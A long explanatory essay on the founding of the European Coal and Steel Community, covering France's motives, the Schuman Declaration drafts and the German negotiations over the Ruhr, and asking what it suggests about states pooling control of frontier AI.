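# When States Pool Control of Strategically Decisive Industries: The Coal and Steel Community and Frontier AI

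## What does it mean for states to pool control of an industry?

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and West Germany place all of their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, within an organisation that other European countries could join. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community, from which the institutions of today's European Union descend. Governments have signed many agreements about trade in important goods, but they have very rarely agreed to obey decisions they dislike about an industry they would need in a war. These six did so only six years after some of them had been fighting each other.

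Some people now wonder whether states could do something similar with the most capable AI systems. Answering that requires knowing exactly what the six states agreed to and which of their circumstances made the agreement possible.

Schuman proposed action on "one limited but decisive point" (European Union, *Schuman Declaration May 1950*). Governments would appoint independent people to the High Authority, with equal representation, and its decisions would bind France, Germany and any other member, subject to some means of appeal. It would modernise production, supply coal and steel on identical terms in every member's market, develop exports, and equalise and improve workers' living conditions. Schuman distinguished the scheme from a cartel, in which firms restrict sales and divide up national markets to keep profits high. The scheme also differed from nationalisation, because the *Treaty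 establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) left the ownership of firms unchanged (Article 83). A private German steelmaker stayed private and German, but the High Authority could now give it orders.

### Control, capacity and the word "supranational"

People use "pooling" for two different arrangements. Pooled control is joint decision-making over an industry that binds a member state even when it objects. Under the 1951 treaty, for example, the High Authority could decide by majority vote, and France had to comply even if its government disagreed. Pooled capacity is shared money, machines or staff, with each state keeping control of its own industry.

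Europe gained a new example of pooled capacity on 2 December 2026. According to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the Élysée, the French president's office, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are joining with the European Commission to combine public computing capacity and private investment in an AI research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion, with operations starting in the second quarter of 2027. Five of the seven states founded the Coal and Steel Community, and the French text uses the verb *mutualiser*, to pool. But under this arrangement each state keeps authority over its own AI companies.

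If states have pooled only capacity, a member that disagrees with a decision can withhold its money or leave, and its own industry carries on as before. If they have pooled control, it has to comply with the decision.

"Supranational" describes a body that has authority of its own over member states and their firms. The High Authority is the standard example. It had nine members, no more than two from any one country, and Article 9 of the treaty barred them from seeking or accepting instructions from any government. In an intergovernmental body, the governments decide. *Intergovernmentalism* (Verdun 2020) mentions the United Nations as a place where member states bargain in this way. Jean Monnet, who ran France's Planning Commissariat and wrote the first draft of the declaration with two colleagues, recalled in *Uniting Men* that the only experience to draw on in 1950 was ordinary international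 co-operation, which served mainly as a warning because its institutions could not take decisions.

Pescatore (2002), in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification*, finds the word "supranational" only once in the treaty, in Article 9, and notes that it disappeared after a later treaty merged the executives of the European Communities. Pescatore, a former judge at the Communities' Court of Justice, thought the reality had outlived the term, since the member states went on accepting "massive doses of supranationality" in the form of common rules on markets, competition and tax. Who can overrule whom is therefore a better guide to whether states have pooled control than the label is.

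Ministers from several governments can pool control without a supranational body if they vote by majority and the losers must obey. In the second half of 1965, France under Charles de Gaulle stopped attending Council meetings of the European Communities, partly to resist a move to majority voting. As Verdun recounts, the quarrel ended in January 1966 with a compromise that let each state keep a veto where it had a "very important national interest" at stake. Because any such state could now block a decision on those matters, control over them was no longer pooled, whatever the treaties provided.

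Pooling also does not have to cover every aspect of an industry. For instance, the six member states kept their own trade policies towards the rest of the world, subject to some limits in the treaty.

### Why coal and steel were decisive in 1950

Steel went into guns, tanks and warships as well as railways, machinery and buildings, so a country without enough of it would struggle both to arm itself and to rebuild after a war.

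In 1950, making steel required iron ore and coking coal. The ore contains iron bound to oxygen. Coking coal, when baked without air, turns into coke, a hard, porous form of carbon. In a blast furnace, burning coke supplies both the heat and the carbon monoxide that strips oxygen from the ore. The resulting molten iron contains too much carbon, so a second furnace burns most of it off to leave steel. Ordinary coal is a poor substitute, so a steel industry without its own coking coal had to buy it.

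The Ruhr, in western Germany, had the coking coal, and Lorraine, in eastern France, had a huge field of iron ore. Before the First World War the two regions worked as a single industrial system that, according to the Institute of Economics (1925), supplied most of the coal, iron and steel used on the European continent. The new border of 1918 split that system. Alsace and part of Lorraine changed hands in 1871, 1918, 1940 and 1945. Monnet described the deposits as a triangle that historical frontiers had cut up artificially, and thought that neither country felt secure unless it controlled all of it. Coal and steel were both the key to economic power and the raw material of weapons, and Monnet compared their symbolic importance in 1950 to that of nuclear energy a generation later.

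Contrary to common opinion, France was supplying Germany with practically no iron ore by 1950, according to Le Monde's *The Ruhr has replaced the United States as France's main coal supplier* (1950), published two days after the declaration. The pool therefore did not simply put an existing exchange of French ore for German coke on a legal footing. German steelmakers had learned to do without French ore. Alexander Donges (2024) explains in *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning* that they increased imports to make up for losing the Lorraine deposits in the First World War.

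France did depend on German coal, and its dependence was growing. It bought an average of 388,000 tonnes a month from the Ruhr in 1948 and about 657,000 tonnes a month in 1949, while its imports of American coal fell from about 747,000 tonnes a month in 1948 to zero in February and March 1950. France and the Saar, a German coal district then under French control, also sent West Germany 4.15 million tonnes of coal in 1949, about half of what the Ruhr sent France that year. European Memories' *Schuman 70* describes a more symmetrical need, with West Germany short of iron and France short of coal and coke. Both accounts can be true, because a country can be short of iron without buying ore from its neighbour. But the claim that each side held something the other needed requires evidence from 1950, and the map alone is not enough.

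An industry can also stop being decisive. Pescatore, writing as the treaty was about to expire, observed that coal and steel, which had once supported the whole economy and might have been used to wage war, could no longer survive without state aid.

### The Community in dates

- 9 May 1950: Schuman makes the proposal.
- 18 April 1951: ministers of the six states sign the treaty in Paris.
- 23 July 1952: the treaty enters into force. According to the UK Parliament's *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, the last two ratifications, by Luxembourg and West Germany, came that same day.
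- 10 February 1953: the common market opens for coal, iron ore and scrap, and a trainload of German coal crosses into France without paying customs duty, an event that CVCE's *The founding of the European Communities* takes as the start of the transition.
- 1 May 1953: the market opens for steel, according to an unsigned summary, *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, ECSC Treaty*.
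- 1 July 1967: the High Authority merges with the executives of two younger organisations, the European Economic Community and Euratom, to form a single Commission.
- 23 July 2002: the treaty expires after the fifty years that its authors had set. Bower (2002) describes the ceremony in Brussels, where the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, lowered the Community's flag and handed it to the head of its consultative committee, the only one of its institutions still in existence.

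### Frontier AI, and why people compare it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, such as writing software, translating and analysing documents. The frontier moves, so a model can be on it one year and ordinary the next. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Annachiara Magenta (2026), reporting on the European debate for Eunews, ties compute to the European Union's ability to defend its strategic autonomy. Training produces the model weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough compute can run the model, and a thief can copy the file, which is not possible with a steelworks.

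The argument that AI is now decisive resembles Monnet's argument about steel, because both industries feed military and economic strength. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, lists military targeting, cyber operations, intelligence analysis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the things that increasingly depend on AI. Control of the industry is also uneven. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Other countries can adopt foreign systems and risk coercion, or do without and fall behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly warns that dependence on American or Chinese companies would expose a country's economic, strategic and political systems to decisions made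 elsewhere. The evidence for AI's importance is less settled than it was for steel. By 1950 two world wars had shown what steel could do, while the case for AI rests more on expectations about the next few years.

Scholars of AI governance have mostly looked to other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the particle physics laboratory CERN, financial standard-setters and various arms control treaties, but not the Coal and Steel Community. States pool capacity at CERN, and few of the other arrangements, if any, let a joint body overrule a government on how it runs its own industry. The Coal and Steel Community did, which makes it one of the few precedents for those who want such a body for AI.

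### Seven questions to put to the cases

At least seven conditions could plausibly explain why the six states agreed, but for now each is only a guess. A condition may have been present in 1951 by coincidence. If it was also present where governments tried and failed to pool an industry, it cannot explain why the six succeeded, although a pool might still need it.

1. Expiring advantage. Did the state that proposed the pool expect to lose soon the control or leverage it had? West German steelworks outproduced French ones in every month from November 1949 to March 1950, by Le Monde's count, while the occupying powers still set limits on German industry.
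2. Compensation for the stronger side. Did the state with the most to give up get something it valued more than sole control? Without that, it is hard to see why it would sign.
3. Mutual dependence. Did each side need an input that the other controlled? The coal and ore figures make this less obvious for 1950 than it looks on a map.
4. Outside sponsor. Did a stronger power press for the deal and protect the countries that joined it? If so, the members may have been agreeing with their protector as much as with each other.
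5. Countable industry. Could inspectors find the plants and measure what came out of them? Spartacus Educational's *Schuman Plan* quotes the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, on a private letter in which Schuman argued that rearmament always shows first in rising output of coal, iron and steel, so that a joint organisation would let each country spot the early signs.
6. Power over the owners. Could governments make the firms obey the joint body? The treaty left the mines and mills with their owners, so a promise by a government was worth only as much as its hold over them.
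7. Limits on what is given up. Was the scope narrow, did governments keep some check on the joint body, and could members escape or wait for the treaty to run out? Monnet's first draft spoke of a breach in national sovereignty "narrow enough to secure consent", though also deep enough to lead on to European unity.

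## Why did France propose a coal and steel pool in 1950?

In 1945 the French government wanted to take the Ruhr away from Germany. Five years later it offered to put French and German coal and steel under one authority in which both countries would have equal weight. French ministers still worried about Germany, but their control over German industry depended on the Americans and the British, who were preparing to give up that control.

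### From detaching the Ruhr to supervising it

German armies had invaded France three times in seventy years. After the war, Charles de Gaulle's provisional government asked its allies to separate the Ruhr and the Rhineland from Germany and to put the Ruhr's mines and steelworks under international control. The Ruhr lay in the British occupation zone, so France could not do this alone. The European Union's research service sums up French policy in these years as an attempt to prevent Germany's recovery by breaking up its territory and disarming it.

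French recovery also depended on the Ruhr. Under the Monnet Plan, which the government adopted in January 1947, officials steered investment into coal, electricity, steel, cement, transport and farm machinery. They aimed to regain 1929 output by 1948 and exceed it by a quarter by 1950. A bigger French steel industry would need still more Ruhr coke. A German steel revival therefore threatened the Plan, because German mills would use coke that French mills needed and would undersell them.

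The Americans and the British refused to detach the Ruhr from Germany. They were paying to feed their own occupation zones, and as the Cold War set in they wanted a West Germany that could support itself. Monnet concluded early that France needed a positive proposal. *Un changement d'espérance* (Rieben, Nathusius et al., 2000) reproduces a secret memorandum of 24 July 1947 in which he told Georges Bidault, then foreign minister, that the success of the American aid offer depended partly on France. He argued that France had to win acceptance for a German settlement that developed German resources for the whole of Europe, within a framework that kept the peace.

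France had more success in the Saar, which lay in its own occupation zone. It put a customs border between the Saar and the rest of Germany in December 1946, then brought the territory into the French customs and currency area. This gave France the Saar's coal but led to an ongoing dispute with the new government in Bonn. In March 1950 France signed agreements with the Saar's government that included a fifty-year lease on the mines. Relations with Bonn were already bad by then. Robert Mischlich, a member of Foreign Minister Robert Schuman's staff, recalled Schuman's visit to Bonn that January as icy.

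France had to settle for international supervision of the Ruhr. In June 1948 it accepted the creation of a West German state in return for the International Authority for the Ruhr, which six governments set up by an agreement of April 1949. The Authority decided how much of the region's coal, coke and steel Germany had to export and how much it could keep. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. A decision needed eight of the fifteen votes. France and the Benelux countries had six between them, so France needed the support of at least one of the United States, Britain and West Germany.

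The Authority allocated the Ruhr's output but could not set production levels, and it did not own or manage any mines or mills. It relied on the occupying powers for enforcement. West Germans resented that it supervised only their country, because French steelworks were not subject to any outside supervision.

France's partners were losing interest in the Authority too. Bernard Clappier, Schuman's chief of staff, recalled that in the spring of 1950 the plan to abolish it became more definite every week. The American, British and West German governments supported the plan, which France opposed.

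### A rising steel limit and dearer coal

The occupying powers also capped German steel production at 7.5 million tonnes a year in 1946, then raised the cap to about 11 million in 1947 over Bidault's protests. By the spring of 1950 the West German government was asking for 14 million, and according to the European Union the Americans and the British intended to lift the limits from the middle of May. The Allies had already loosened other controls. West Germany gained its own constitution and government in 1949, and that November the Allies agreed to stop dismantling many of its steelworks.

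German mines also charged foreign customers more than German ones, so a steel mill in Lorraine paid more than one in the Ruhr for the same coal, even before transport costs. The Ruhr Authority could allocate a tonnage of coal to France, but France had not secured the German domestic price for it.

At the end of 1949, according to Rieben and colleagues, the steel division of the United Nations' economic commission for Europe warned in a report that European governments had rebuilt their steel industries without coordinating and were heading for waste and a serious crisis. Steelmakers were preparing to respond with cartels. In February 1950 Monnet attended a talk on the report by André Philip, a French politician who had worked on it. Monnet wrote to him three days later that states would have to accept less sovereignty and create an international authority whose decisions they had to carry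 out, but admitted he was "very perplexed" about how to achieve this.

### Acheson asks France to lead

Schuman had a deadline. On 15 September 1949, in Washington, his American and British counterparts, Dean Acheson and Ernest Bevin, asked him to think about Germany's future and bring back ideas. American pressure continued through the autumn. In a telegram of 19 October, published by CVCE, Acheson wrote that the "key to progress towards integration is in French hands" and that France needed to act promptly for the sake of its own future. His reasons were mainly political. He thought economic integration would help Europe adjust, but he did not accept that it was the only or main cure for Europe's dollar shortage. In *Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman (30 October 1949)*, Acheson asked France to take the initiative on a common Western policy that would bring West Germany into Western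 Europe as soon as possible.

Acheson gave Schuman an invitation and limited time to act on it, but he did not ask for a coal and steel pool, and these messages contain no design for one. The three ministers were due to meet again in London on 10 May 1950, and Clappier called that meeting the "detonator" of the plan.

### Monnet's argument of 3 May

Monnet set out his reasoning in a note to Schuman dated 1 May 1950, which he revised two days later. He began with the Cold War, writing in *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet (3 May 1950)* (Monnet, 1950) that leaders on both sides had fixed on the single aim of making the enemy give in, which had made their thinking rigid and would lead to a clash. He argued that words would not change this, and that somebody had to take practical action on one limited but decisive point to change the terms of every other problem.

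He then argued that neither of the obvious answers for Germany would work. Reunification required the Americans and Soviets to agree, which nobody could imagine. Bringing West Germany into the Western bloc as things stood would make West Germans appear to accept the division of their country. It would also raise the question of arming them, which in his view would provoke the Soviet Union and lead to war. Yet the Americans would insist on bringing West Germany in, because they wanted action and had no other idea. They also doubted France's strength, and some people were already thinking of replacing it.

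Monnet's economic argument for the pool began with German steel. French industrialists believed that Germany made steel at a price they could not match. Germany was asking to raise its output from 11 to 14 million tonnes (10 to 14 in Monnet's version of 1 May), while French output was flat or falling. "We will refuse, but the Americans will insist," Monnet wrote, and he expected France to give in. He predicted that German mills would then dump steel abroad at artificially low prices. French firms would demand protection, the removal of trade barriers would stop and the pre-war cartels would return. Germany might look eastwards for markets, which could lead to political deals there. France would sink back into limiting output in order to feel safe, a habit Monnet called Malthusianism.

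He expected the London conference to start this sequence. The Americans did not want that outcome, however, and would accept another solution if it was dynamic and constructive, especially if France proposed it. Under a common authority, French and German industry would start from the same position and expand together, competing without either dominating the other.

Finally, Monnet argued that only France could take the initiative. In his view, the existing European organisations had made no real progress in two years, and bringing sovereign states together in councils would never unite Europe. If France kept silent, he expected fear to drive the other countries to gather round the United States. Britain would move closer to Washington, Germany would grow and rearm, and France would decline.

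Monnet was arguing for his plan, so he had a reason to make the alternatives look grim. He gave no production costs, and he did not explain how a common authority would put French mills on an equal footing with German ones if the Germans were simply more efficient. His point about the steel limit was stronger, because the limit had already risen once against French wishes. When Schuman asked about the plan's economic risks, Clappier gave him much the same assessment, answering that they were no greater than the risks of losing the Ruhr Authority, which was likely to happen anyway.

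This is good evidence that France had an expiring advantage, the first of the seven conditions. The man who designed the pool expected France's hold on German steel to lapse, and the minister's closest adviser expected the Ruhr Authority to lapse too. Both wanted France to make its offer while it still had something to give up.

### What else could France have done?

France could have tried to prolong the Allied controls, but Monnet thought this would only delay defeat, and events soon supported him. War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and in September Acheson asked France and Britain to accept German troops in the defence of Western Europe. After that, France probably could not have limited German steel production by itself.

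Another option was a private cartel, which steelmakers had tried before. In September 1926 the producers of Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar formed the International Steel Cartel and gave each national group a share of total output. Germany had about 40% and France a little over 30%. Groups that exceeded their share paid a fine of four dollars a tonne into a common fund, which compensated groups that fell short. German producers repeatedly exceeded their share and came to resent the fines. The arrangement broke down when demand collapsed in the Depression, and in 1933 the steelmakers replaced it with an export cartel.

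Monnet thought a new cartel would be worse than useless, because it would let people who wanted to limit output make the decisions, when his Plan was meant to raise it. He warned Philip that in a half-free economy interest groups were at least more permanent than governments, if not stronger. On 9 May his colleague Pierre Uri, an economist, wrote a note for the press on how the pool would differ from a cartel. In a cartel, Uri explained, producers make secret agreements to fix a price high enough to keep the least efficient firms alive, and the better-placed firms earn extra profit. The High Authority would work in public view and would use quotas and price equalisation only during a transition.

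Sceptics could reasonably have asked how temporary those measures would be. The first draft of the declaration stated without qualification that production quotas and price equalisation "will be necessary". Later drafts made them transitional, a change that Monnet credited to Uri, and the final text replaced the word "quotas" with a "plan" for production and investment.

The alternative was a partnership with Britain, which Monnet would once have preferred. In June 1940 he helped inspire a proposal to merge Britain and France into a single state. In April 1948 he still wrote to Bidault that only a Western federation that included Britain could solve Europe's problems in time. By May 1950 he had given up on this. He told Schuman that Britain would accept nothing that loosened its ties with the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth, or that committed it to Europe further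 than the United States had committed itself. A partnership with Britain would also not have settled what to do about German steel.

### Nine drafts in three weeks

Monnet worked out his reasons for acting while walking in the Alps that spring, but he returned to Paris in early April without a plan for how to do it. On 12 April he met Paul Reuter, a law professor who advised the foreign ministry. By Reuter's account, Monnet first raised the idea of a joint Franco-German parliament. He then suggested reviving something like Lotharingia, the medieval kingdom between France and Germany, which would include the Dutch, the Belgians, the Luxembourgers, the Swiss and the people of Lorraine, Alsace and the Saar. Reuter objected that people on the border had suffered too much to accept any loosening of the tie to their own country. He proposed an economic project there instead, and because the border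 regions depended on heavy industry, this led to coal and steel. The group did not agree to cover the whole coal and steel industry of both countries until Sunday 16 April.

Monnet's team wrote nine drafts between 17 April and 6 May, according to the dates in CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration*. The first draft focused more openly on France and Germany than the final text did. It described a Franco-German union as the aim and coal and steel as the first stage, and Monnet added by hand that other European countries could join. Reuter sketched an authority with equal French and German representation under a president both sides accepted. The word "supranational" first appeared in the fourth draft. Monnet disliked it and replaced it in the next version with a plain statement that the High Authority's decisions would be enforceable in the member countries.

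In the declaration's more cautious last paragraph, France stated that the High Authority would take account of the Ruhr Authority's powers and the obligations imposed on Germany for as long as these lasted. France was offering equality inside the new body without giving up the old controls in advance.

Monnet first sent the plan to the office of Bidault, by then prime minister, because Clappier had missed one of their regular lunches and Monnet thought this meant Schuman was not interested. Clappier then asked for a copy and gave it to Schuman on Friday 28 April. Schuman took it home to Metz for the weekend and accepted it on Monday. According to the European Union, Monnet failed to convince Bidault, but Clappier believed that the text never reached Bidault. Years later Bidault told Clappier that he would not have adopted the plan, because he objected to the High Authority. If the dates are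 right, Schuman had already agreed to the plan when Monnet finished the memorandum of 3 May, so the memorandum probably served to give Schuman arguments to use with other people.

Very few people knew about the plan in advance. CVCE, in *From the Schuman Plan to the signing of the ECSC Treaty*, explains that Monnet and Schuman deliberately excluded the coal and steel producers, since French business leaders would have objected and German ones would have become suspicious. Schuman also left out members of parliament, fearing that they would argue about the institutions and neglect the project. He and Monnet bypassed the ambassadors too.

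However, Étienne Hirsch, the only one of Monnet's inner group with practical knowledge of French industry, worried about the shock to French firms and got permission to consult two people from the industry. The president of the state coal company told him that competition would only speed up closures that were coming anyway in the small southern coalfields. Alexis Aron, a respected steel expert, read the papers and said, "It's this or death."

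The last steps took three days. René Pleven and René Mayer, two ministers who knew the secret, got the weekly cabinet meeting moved from Wednesday 10 May, when Schuman had to be in London, to Tuesday 9 May. Acheson, passing through Paris on 8 May, heard the plan and approved. Mischlich secretly took it to Adenauer. His memoirs date the handover to 9 May, but Adenauer's two replies and his aide's diary are dated 8 May. On Tuesday, Schuman waited for news of Adenauer's consent before he spoke, and by then the cabinet had finished its business. Monnet gathered that Schuman was even harder to hear than usual, and most ministers learned the exact terms from the next day's newspapers.

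### Documented motives and inferred ones

In *The Declaration of 9 May 1950*, Schuman (1950) gave peace as the reason for the pool and a European federation as the goal. He did not mention the German request for 14 million tonnes, the American pressure or the price at which German mills could sell. Monnet raised these in papers he wrote for Schuman alone, which are the best evidence of what worried the planners that spring.

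Coal's part in France's motives is harder to establish. Historians often explain the plan by France's need for Ruhr coke, and Rieben and colleagues stress that French steelmaking depended on it, but the memorandum of 3 May does not contain the word "coal". The drafts provide some of the missing evidence. In the first, Monnet's group called the sale of coal and steel on identical terms in both markets an "essential objective". Identical terms would have ended the higher export price.

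The claim that France wanted control over German steel rests mostly on inference. Soutou, in *9th May 1950. The Schuman Declaration*, argues that a supranational body was the only way to make Germans accept French control of their steel industry without open discrimination. In the French original he adds that control was of course also one of the aims, but the English translation reverses the meaning of this remark. His reading fits the facts well, since the Ruhr Authority had failed to win German acceptance because it was one-sided. The private letter that Adenauer later quoted, about spotting rearmament early in the output figures, gives some direct support. But the letter of 7 May from Schuman to Adenauer that Rieben and colleagues print has no such passage. Mischlich carried two letters, so the remark may have been in the other.

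The French gave different accounts of German rearmament to different people. Monnet told Schuman that arming Germany would lead to war. *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (Acheson, 1950) reports that a few days later a French source told the Americans that the pool would end French fear of German aggression and so remove any basis for opposing German rearmament. Neither statement settles what Schuman thought. The French source presented the second as a personal view, and it was also what an American official would have wanted to hear.

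Monnet had privately recommended federation to both Bidault and Schuman two years before the press conference, so it was more than a way to present the plan to the public. Nothing came of his recommendation at the time, but in May 1950 Schuman had to go to London with a policy on Germany, and the old one was about to run out.

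## Why did Germany and four other states accept, and why did Britain refuse?

Adenauer accepted Schuman's offer on the day it reached him, but turning it into a treaty took another eleven months. The talks opened in Paris in June 1950 and nearly failed that winter because the West Germans and the occupying powers could not agree on what to do with the Ruhr's steel companies and their coal mines. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg each held out for concessions too, mostly protection for an industry that was weak or essential to them. Britain, which produced more coal and steel than any of the six, did not join the talks.

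### What Adenauer gained

In May 1950 West Germany was a year old and only partly governed itself. Under the Occupation Statute, which listed the powers the Americans, British and French had kept, three Allied high commissioners could overrule its government. West Germany was also still subject to the steel cap and the Ruhr Authority, and France faced no equivalent of either.

Schuman's plan would bind France and West Germany to the same rules, and Germans would help apply them. CVCE describes equal treatment as a long-standing German demand. The plan also tied West Germany to its Western neighbours in a way that a later government would find hard to undo, and Adenauer put that ahead of reunification. According to TIME's *Western Europe until the year 2001*, he told the Bundestag that reunification would have to come second to joining the West's defence.

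West Germany had little control to hand over, even though it was the biggest producer among the six and so seemed to have the most to lose. Adenauer gave up the prospect of sole German control of the Ruhr in return for an immediate share in running it, along with a share in running French and Belgian industry. This fits the second condition, compensation for the stronger side, though France sacrificed little to provide it, because it gave up controls that it expected to lose anyway.

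Adenauer made concessions to end Allied controls that were already crumbling, partly because the Allies had set no date for lifting them. West German mills made about 12.1 million tons of steel in 1950, according to figures a British minister gave in Parliament (Hansard, 1951). That was above the Allied limit of about 11 million, but the limit still stood. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1951) shows that in February 1951 Washington wanted the limits on production and capacity gone by the time West Germany ratified the treaty, and hoped that France would promise this. The treaty therefore set a deadline for a concession that was already likely.

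### What the Ruhr's owners stood to lose

Most German business leaders welcomed the plan in May 1950. The steelmakers turned against it from October, by which time they could see what they might lose.

Many Ruhr steel companies owned coal mines, an arrangement Germans called *Verbundwirtschaft* (combined operation), so their mills did not have to compete for coal when it was scarce. The Ruhr's mines also sold their output through a single agency, the Deutscher Kohlenverkauf (DKV), so one German organisation controlled who got Ruhr coal. Both arrangements gave German mills an advantage over French ones, and the French wanted to end or limit them.

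Günter Henle, an industrialist who sat in the Bundestag for Adenauer's party, supported a competitive common market but argued that separating the mines from the mills would destroy Germany's ability to compete. He also disliked the High Authority's wide powers.

### Schumacher against, the unions in favour

The main opposition party, the Social Democrats, rejected the plan from the left. Its leader, Kurt Schumacher, feared that joining a Western bloc would deepen Germany's division. The party had also called for public ownership of the Ruhr's heavy industry, which the plan left with its private owners.

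By March 1951 Schumacher was telling American officials that their support for the plan was part of a Franco-American conspiracy against German workers. He said there could be no talk of equality while Germany had to prop up an artificially swollen French steel industry, and warned that Germany would make no military contribution while the Allies sponsored such schemes. John McCloy, the American high commissioner, reported these remarks to Washington in a telegram from his liaison office in Bonn (McCloy 1951). His staff there thought Schumacher was so fierce partly because he doubted that the unions would follow him.

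*Transatlantic policy networks and the formation of core Europe* (Leucht, 2008) traces the position of the main union federation, the DGB, to which many Social Democrats belonged. The DGB liked the plan's promise to raise living standards and expected seats on the High Authority's consultative committee. It cared most about codetermination, the right of workers to sit on company boards with the same weight as shareholders. The steel industry had introduced this in 1947. In early January 1951 the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, announced that the government would abolish it there, and the DGB made its support for the treaty depend on the outcome.

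Adenauer gave way, and the codetermination law followed on 10 April 1951, eight days before the six governments signed the treaty. Leucht argues that the Schuman Plan helped force the law, and that historians who treat it as a purely domestic concession miss this. The timing supports the argument, although a government facing a united union movement might have conceded anyway.

The unions objected to part of the deal. CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr* lists a letter of 13 April 1951 in which a senior French official in Germany reported the unions' strong opposition to dissolving the DKV. Schumacher had said that dissolving it would bring unemployment and lower living standards for miners.

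### The fight over the trusts

The Allies had decided to break up the Ruhr's industrial groups before Schuman made his proposal, and they had the legal power to do it themselves. Law 27, which the Allied high commissioners issued in May 1950, provided for splitting the big coal and steel companies into smaller independent ones. The breakup was formally separate from the Paris talks.

In October, Robert Bowie, an American antitrust lawyer and McCloy's general counsel, tried to enforce new regulations under Law 27 that ordered the immediate break-up of six steel corporations. Nobody had consulted the West German government. Three days later, on 13 October, it demanded a revision of the Occupation Statute and the end of the Ruhr Authority, and Adenauer threatened to call his delegation home from Paris.

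This threat would have carried less weight a year earlier. But the Korean War had begun in June, and the Americans now wanted German troops and German arms production, which they could not easily get by giving orders. *Aufzeichnung des Referenten Böker* (Böker, 1951), a German diplomat's secret report on a tour of the United States, describes a committee in Washington planning how to use foreign industry for American rearmament. Its members were considering jeeps from Volkswagen and armour plate from Krupp.

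The Korean War gave Adenauer less leverage than this might suggest. Böker also found that Washington had put off the question of German troops for several months. France had asked for the delay, and some Americans thought the Germans were demanding too much in return for their help. General Eisenhower reportedly told senators that he did not want to approach Germany as a beggar. So when the Ruhr negotiations peaked in February and March 1951, the Americans were in less of a hurry than they had been in the autumn.

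In Paris, meanwhile, Monnet had asked for strict rules against cartels. A French draft of 27 October banned agreements to fix prices, set production quotas or divide up markets. Companies would need the High Authority's permission to merge, and no merger could give one group more than a fifth of the market. The German delegation proposed much looser rules, which would allow cartels if the High Authority approved them. William Tomlinson, an official at the American embassy in Paris, told a German diplomat that even the slightest exception to a ban would let the cartels back in. Bowie and other Americans helped write the French drafts, which became Articles 65 and 66 of the treaty.

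The German delegation would not accept these articles until it knew what would happen to the Ruhr companies, and on 17 December the conference broke off. The next day Monnet urged the Americans to finish breaking up the Ruhr groups and warned that France would not accept the treaty otherwise.

French and American officials met in his office on 19 December to settle a joint position. They left out the British, who preferred public ownership of the Ruhr's industries, and McCloy thought the British would not dare to be seen wrecking the conference. The officials agreed that the DKV had to be abolished, that the West German government should not be allowed to save it by taking it over, and that steel companies could keep some of their mines in particular cases. Leucht notes that the French government, which was used to state control at home, did not treat the DKV as a top priority. Monnet may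 have pressed for its abolition to keep the Americans on his side, or because he wanted a competitive market that he could not get through French politics alone.

McCloy and Bowie then negotiated with Adenauer. The hardest argument was over how much of its own coal a steelworks could own. The Americans proposed a limit of 75% of its needs. In a cable to Acheson, quoted in an editors' note to Böker's report, McCloy explained that with a higher share, Ruhr steel companies could expand during a coal shortage that held back every other steelmaker in Europe. France thought such an advantage contradicted the basic premise of the Schuman Plan, and McCloy agreed.

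Adenauer replied that he might lose his majority. Accepting codetermination had weakened his standing with the industrialists, and he feared that they would join the Social Democrats and the unions to defeat the treaty in the Bundestag. One of his closest aides wrote in his diary that the discussion was very sharp, that the chancellor yielded nothing, and that McCloy had almost stopped taking part by the end. But a day after McCloy's cable, Adenauer wrote to say that he would look at the disputed points again.

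The two sides settled in March. Adenauer set out the terms in a memorandum of 14 March 1951:

- West Germany accepted the treaty with its rules against cartels.
- Its twelve big steel companies would become 28 smaller ones. Engelsberg Ideas' *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity* puts the number at 24.
- Steelworks could keep mines that covered up to 75% of their coal needs.

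Adenauer and McCloy had already agreed that the DKV could carry on until 1 October 1952. The Allied High Commission approved the reorganisation plan on 29 March, and the six foreign ministers signed the treaty less than three weeks later.

German industry got better terms than those in the October regulations. Its steelworks kept most of their coal, the DKV gained a year and a half, and the rules against cartels applied to French and Belgian firms as well. But Adenauer's alternative to accepting was weak. If he had walked out of the Paris talks, Law 27 would have stayed in force, and the Allies would probably have broken up the companies anyway, without giving West Germany equal status or lifting the steel limits.

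The settlement also matters for the sixth condition, power over the owners. The Ruhr companies did not agree to their break-up, and an elected government that depended on their support would have struggled to impose it alone. Adenauer could tell them that the occupiers would do it anyway, an argument that few peacetime governments can use with their industrialists.

The dispute continued after the treaty was signed on 18 April 1951. According to another U.S. State Department telegram (1951), Adenauer objected that October to an Allied statement that carrying out Law 27 was essential to fulfilling the Schuman Plan. He added that keeping the Allied groups that controlled German coal and steel would contradict a letter Schuman had written on the day of the signing.

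### What the other four obtained

The Dutch government joined the talks and accepted the principles of the French proposal, but reserved the right to withdraw its acceptance if they proved unworkable. The Netherlands produced little coal and even less steel, and mainly bought from its neighbours. Its negotiators worried that the High Authority would answer to nobody and might be run by France and Germany, so they insisted on a Council of Ministers in which the six governments could check it.

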